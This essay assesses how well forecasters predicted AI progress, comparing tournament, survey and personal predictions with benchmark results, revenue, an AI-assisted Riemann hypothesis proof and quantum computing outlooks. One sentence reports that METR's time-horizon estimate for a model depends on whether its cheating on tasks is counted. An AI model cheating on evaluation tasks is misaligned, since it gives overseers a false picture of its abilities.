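The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, tried to connect short-term accuracy with long-term views. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

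Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to outcomes that later occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
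| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups finished their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Someone who had trusted them equally should now trust the experts more about AI, but how much more depends on whether the four results are independent evidence. If they are, multiplying the probabilities in each column gives about 0.2 percent for the experts and 0.003 percent for the superforecasters, a ratio of roughly 65 to 1. But all four results depended on advances in language models. If they count as one piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to that of the average probabilities, 24.6 and 9.7 percent, or 2.5 to 1.

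On climate technology, both groups instead overestimated progress, and the experts did worse. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

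The experts in each field expected more from their field's technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. This would make sense if people tend to work on technologies they believe in. It may also help explain why the most and least accurate groups differed overall by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

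Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The no-change rule's good average score doesn't justify using it for AGI, since it would forecast that AGI never arrives.

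Other superforecasters had already made the same mistake about AI. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarizes the results. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the crowd on Metaculus and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. Being cautious about predicting dramatic change works well in politics, where most years resemble the last, but it may have misled the superforecasters here.

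### What 421 people expected of 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters with an interest in AI had become much better at predicting benchmarks. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people for forecasts about 2025. About three quarters reported some professional or academic experience with AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the group's median forecasts with the outcomes.

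| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
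| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters underestimated revenue, but only one of their five benchmark medians was too high. People sometimes say they overestimated benchmarks as well, but that description fits Ajeya Cotra better. She came third in the survey, and wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and had expected only about $17 billion in revenue.

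Two of the benchmarks have two starting values each because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), people could answer from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Someone who answered in January knew that the FrontierMath record had jumped from 2 to 24 percent, so the forecasts did not all start from the same score.

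An out-of-date starting figure also explains part of the revenue error. The $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the combined figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times. The same growth from the later figure would have given about $22 billion and closed some 40 percent of the gap. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold in a year.

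The survey also included four questions on whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigned to its own models. It raised the level for cybersecurity (median forecast 60 percent), biological and similar weapons (30 percent) and autonomy (65 percent). Those three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50 percent each time. Nobody could score the fourth, on persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

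Even benchmark results can change after the deadline. Epoch AI first reported 66.3 percent for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6. The RE-Bench outcome came from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and an untested rival model might have done better.

### Ten predictions for 2026

Cotra then made ten predictions about what AI could do by the end of 2026. She gave five about an 80 percent chance and the five harder ones about 20 percent, and checked them all on August 13 in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

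| Area | About 80% | Status | About 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film good enough for a festival | Not yet |
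| Game design | Make a simple visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad result is clear, since several AI systems got a perfect score. The prediction about a paper is harder to judge. By summer, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that a computer could check, and Cotra at first announced that AI had done what she had thought unlikely. Readers objected that AI still explained its research too badly to write the paper without help. Cotra had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, so she concluded that AI had met the prediction "in spirit".

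She estimated that AI was reaching these tasks 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. Her probabilities imply that about five of the ten should come true by December 31 ($5 \times 0.8 + 5 \times 0.2$). Counting the visual novel and the paper, four had come true by mid-August, with about 60 percent of the forecasting period gone, which fits her estimate. Without those two, only two had come true, and AI was behind schedule. Her conclusion depends heavily on two doubtful verdicts, though she also considered how close AI had come to the remaining tasks.

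Two AI models did much of the checking and gave conflicting answers about the birthday party. One answer was that an AI had probably organized such a party without anyone documenting it, and the other was that this had not happened. Cotra leaned toward the second answer but left the question open. She might have avoided the problem by naming a test in January, such as giving five agents a budget and a guest list and asking the parents to grade the parties.

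One of her numerical forecasts already looked too low in early March. Her median forecast for the longest 50 percent time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours. But METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is below 24 hours if cheating counts as failure and far above it if cheating counts as success, so the final judgment of her forecast could depend on how cheating is counted.

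### Two lists graded by their authors

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades the previous year's. It counts 33 of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48 percent if only hits count, 57 percent if partly right predictions count as half, and 67 percent if they count in full. The scoring rule matters more for the predictions made in 2025. Two were hits and five were partly right, so their success rate is 20 to 70 percent, depending on the rule.

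The report gives a reason for every verdict and warns readers to be suspicious of the partial ones. It also says that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, because many of the predictions were about unlikely events. That is fair, but the predictions had no probabilities attached, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. A 48 percent success rate would be evidence of too much caution if the forecasters had given each event a 30 percent chance, and of overconfidence if they had given each one 80 percent.

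They did best on what AI companies would do, scoring 75 percent with half credit included, and worst on geopolitics and investment, scoring 38 percent on each. Each of those last two categories had only four predictions, so one more hit in place of a miss would have raised its score to 63 percent. Misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of US export controls.

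The State of AI Report says that every prediction it makes names an event, a threshold and a deadline, but it lists one of its nine open predictions simply as "AGI 2027". Unless its authors have defined AGI elsewhere, that prediction will be much harder to grade than the others.

Rodney Brooks published his predictions in 2018 and has promised to grade them every January until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" a certain year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concluded that they had held up well but he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. For example, he had expected weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, but there are none.

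A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" fails only if the event happens before 2028, so it succeeds even if the technology stalls or never works. Brooks chose his dates when company leaders were promising much earlier ones, so many of his predictions risked being wrong. But readers can learn much less from them about when something will happen than about when it won't.

In his latest update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), published in mid-2026, Brooks retired his long tables. He declared seven predictions correct before their deadlines had passed, leaving 19 open. One of the seven was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to serve ten by the end of 2026, so Brooks was probably safe in ruling out 50 by the end of 2027. He had originally meant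 cars without any human help, but he now also counted services where staff intervene remotely. This made his prediction easier to refute, unlike Amodei's narrowing of "the code" to Anthropic's code.

Brooks is more generous to himself elsewhere. He uses a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened but rely on human help that companies don't disclose. The distinction can be legitimate, but it also lets him keep credit for a prediction that most people would call wrong. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that thing. A strict grader would not, because they are a product of deep learning.

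### Surveys of AI researchers

The surveys by AI Impacts cover more people than any public list. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers given in the fall of 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Smaller groups had answered many of the same questions in 2016 and 2022.

The table shows when machines would be able to do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

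| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The median date for AI to be able to do every task moved by one year between the first two surveys, then by 13 years in the year that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. For the 32 individual tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the average date moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the dates moved later. Most of these tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move, but it is still odd that the date for all tasks together moved so much further.

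The wording of a question had a larger effect than the passage of time. The researchers' median date for machines that can do every occupation was 69 years later than their median for machines that can do every task, even though occupations are made of tasks. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. People who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have reminded them of difficulties. They may also have imagined employers adopting the machines, although the instructions were to consider only what was feasible.

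A subtler change in wording doubled the predicted wait. The researchers asked half of the participants for the year in which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task, and the combined answer was 17 years away. They asked the other half how likely this was within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and those answers put the 50 percent point 34 years away. The published date of 2047 weights both versions equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

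Reporting the answers can add another error. When the Forecasting Research Institute published results from its panel of AI experts in 2025, readers noticed that it had presented some figures as probabilities when the question hadn't asked for them. The institute corrected the wording, according to the discussion under its post *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

In the 2023 survey, researchers also gave dates for 39 specific tasks, and they expected 33 of them within ten years. The slower ones included wiring a new house (17 years), researching and writing a good machine learning paper (19), producing theorems fit for a top mathematics journal (22) and solving a famous open problem in mathematics (27). The researchers therefore expected a robot that could wire a house a decade before an AI that could solve such a problem. In mid-2026 Brooks had seen no laboratory robot that could get around an ordinary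 cluttered home, while AI was already settling open questions in mathematics. The researchers seem to have got the order of the milestones wrong, as well as some of the dates.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the word "independently"

The survey's example of a famous open problem was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. On November 20, 2026, three years after the survey, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. He released 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day.

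Whether this proof fulfils a forecast depends on what the forecasters were asked.

| Forecasters | What AI has to do | Forecast | Does the proof count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Solve one problem from a list "without more input from humans" | 50% by about 2050 | No |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | Solve one "operating independently", with publication in a peer-reviewed journal | Median of December 2035 | No |
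| Expert panel, 2025 | "Solve or substantially assist in solving" one | 60% by 2040 | Yes |

The wording in the last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. AI may have met that standard even earlier, since Williams reports that in September OpenAI released a solution to another of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

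The proof doesn't count under the other two wordings because Alpöge helped. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he first had the search explore a simpler setting, then steered it toward one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He said Claude made a key suggestion near the end. He also chose the problem, whereas the researchers in 2023 were asked about an AI that picks a problem from a list. On Metaculus, the lack of a conventional paper is a separate obstacle.

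A judge should keep to those words and answer No, but that answer doesn't settle whether the forecasters understood the pace of AI. If the chance of success were the same every year, the researchers' 50 percent within 27 years and the panel's 60 percent by 2040 would each imply a chance of only about 7 or 8 percent by November 2026. The forecast of 2050 could still be right only if moving from a guided proof to an unguided one took decades, and Claude's part in the argument makes that hard to believe.

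A single event with a 7 percent chance is not strong evidence of bad forecasting, and the Metaculus forecasters thought early success more likely than their median suggests. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 people together gave a 26.5 percent chance of success before 2030. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), wrote that a week before the proof, forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035". If he meant this question, the comparison exaggerates the error, because the question asked when an AI working alone would solve any of the Millennium Problems and publish the result.

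Asking when a problem will be solved by anyone, rather than by AI, avoids the dispute about how much guidance the AI received. In late 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for anyone to solve the next Millennium Prize Problem was September 2031, according to the page for *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020). To find out what AI can do alone, a laboratory could give a model the remaining problems with one written instruction, send it nothing else, and publish the full record of the attempt. Without such a record, mathematicians will have to rely on the memory of the person who used the model.

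### From next year to 2040

In the Persuasion Tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero. The best short-term forecasters therefore didn't share a view of the long term that others could adopt. This gives little support to the hope that a forecaster with a good record on next year's benchmarks will also be right about the arrival of AGI.

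In the AI 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI mentions Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Scoring the benchmarks can't settle their disagreement about AGI. They could agree on every score for next year and still disagree, because Erdil thinks the scores are a weaker guide to AGI than Lifland does.

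The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and even they may do little to show which group forecasts better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Leaving the verdict to one person avoids a long dispute about definitions, although it also makes the forecast partly about Bostrom. Superforecasters put the chance that he will affirm it at 1 percent, and experts put it at 9 percent. If he doesn't, someone who trusted the groups equally should raise their trust in the superforecasters only from 50 to 52 percent, whereas if he does, their trust in the experts should rise to 90 percent.

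Questions that resolve cleanly may also differ from the ones people care about. Cotra notes that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. A company can train a model on any task it can grade automatically, which is why AI could solve Olympiad problems before it could plan a wedding. Forecasters who have learned that they underestimated progress on benchmarks could overcorrect and expect too much progress on messier work.

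### What carries over to quantum computers

None of the tournament's 38 resolved questions was about quantum computers, and no comparable set of scored forecasts exists for them. The expert survey on breaking RSA-2048 has run since 2019, so the period covered by its first five-year forecasts has ended. No public machine came close to breaking RSA-2048 in that time, so everyone who gave a low probability will score well. But forecasts of 1 percent and 5 percent get almost the same score, although the second treats the event as five times as likely.

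Quantum forecasts are not necessarily too slow just because AI forecasts were. The people who underestimated AI in 2022 also overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture. Like those technologies, quantum computers need new hardware, but falling estimates of what Shor's algorithm requires show that they can also advance through better mathematics, as AI does. The State of AI report scored lower on its hardware predictions (44 percent) than on its research predictions (63 percent), though it made only eight hardware predictions.

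A finding about disagreement may carry over better. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that superforecasters and experts gave similar answers where there was clear past data, and split over things that had never happened. No one has publicly broken RSA-2048, and the experts who answered the 2025 survey on it were split in the same way.

Brooks expects the successful quantum computers of the decade to 2036 to simulate physical systems directly and to matter mainly for materials and physics. He gave no threshold for success, so a grader in 2036 will have to decide which machines were successful. He also doubts that new methods of error correction will emerge and reach large-scale production within ten years. He and Gidney, who forecast very reliable logical operations before 2030, could both be right if a laboratory reaches Gidney's target on a few qubits but nobody manages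 to manufacture the machine at scale. Only Gidney's forecast can receive a Brier score, because he put the chance above 90 percent. He will get 0.01 or less if he is right and at least 0.81 if he is wrong.
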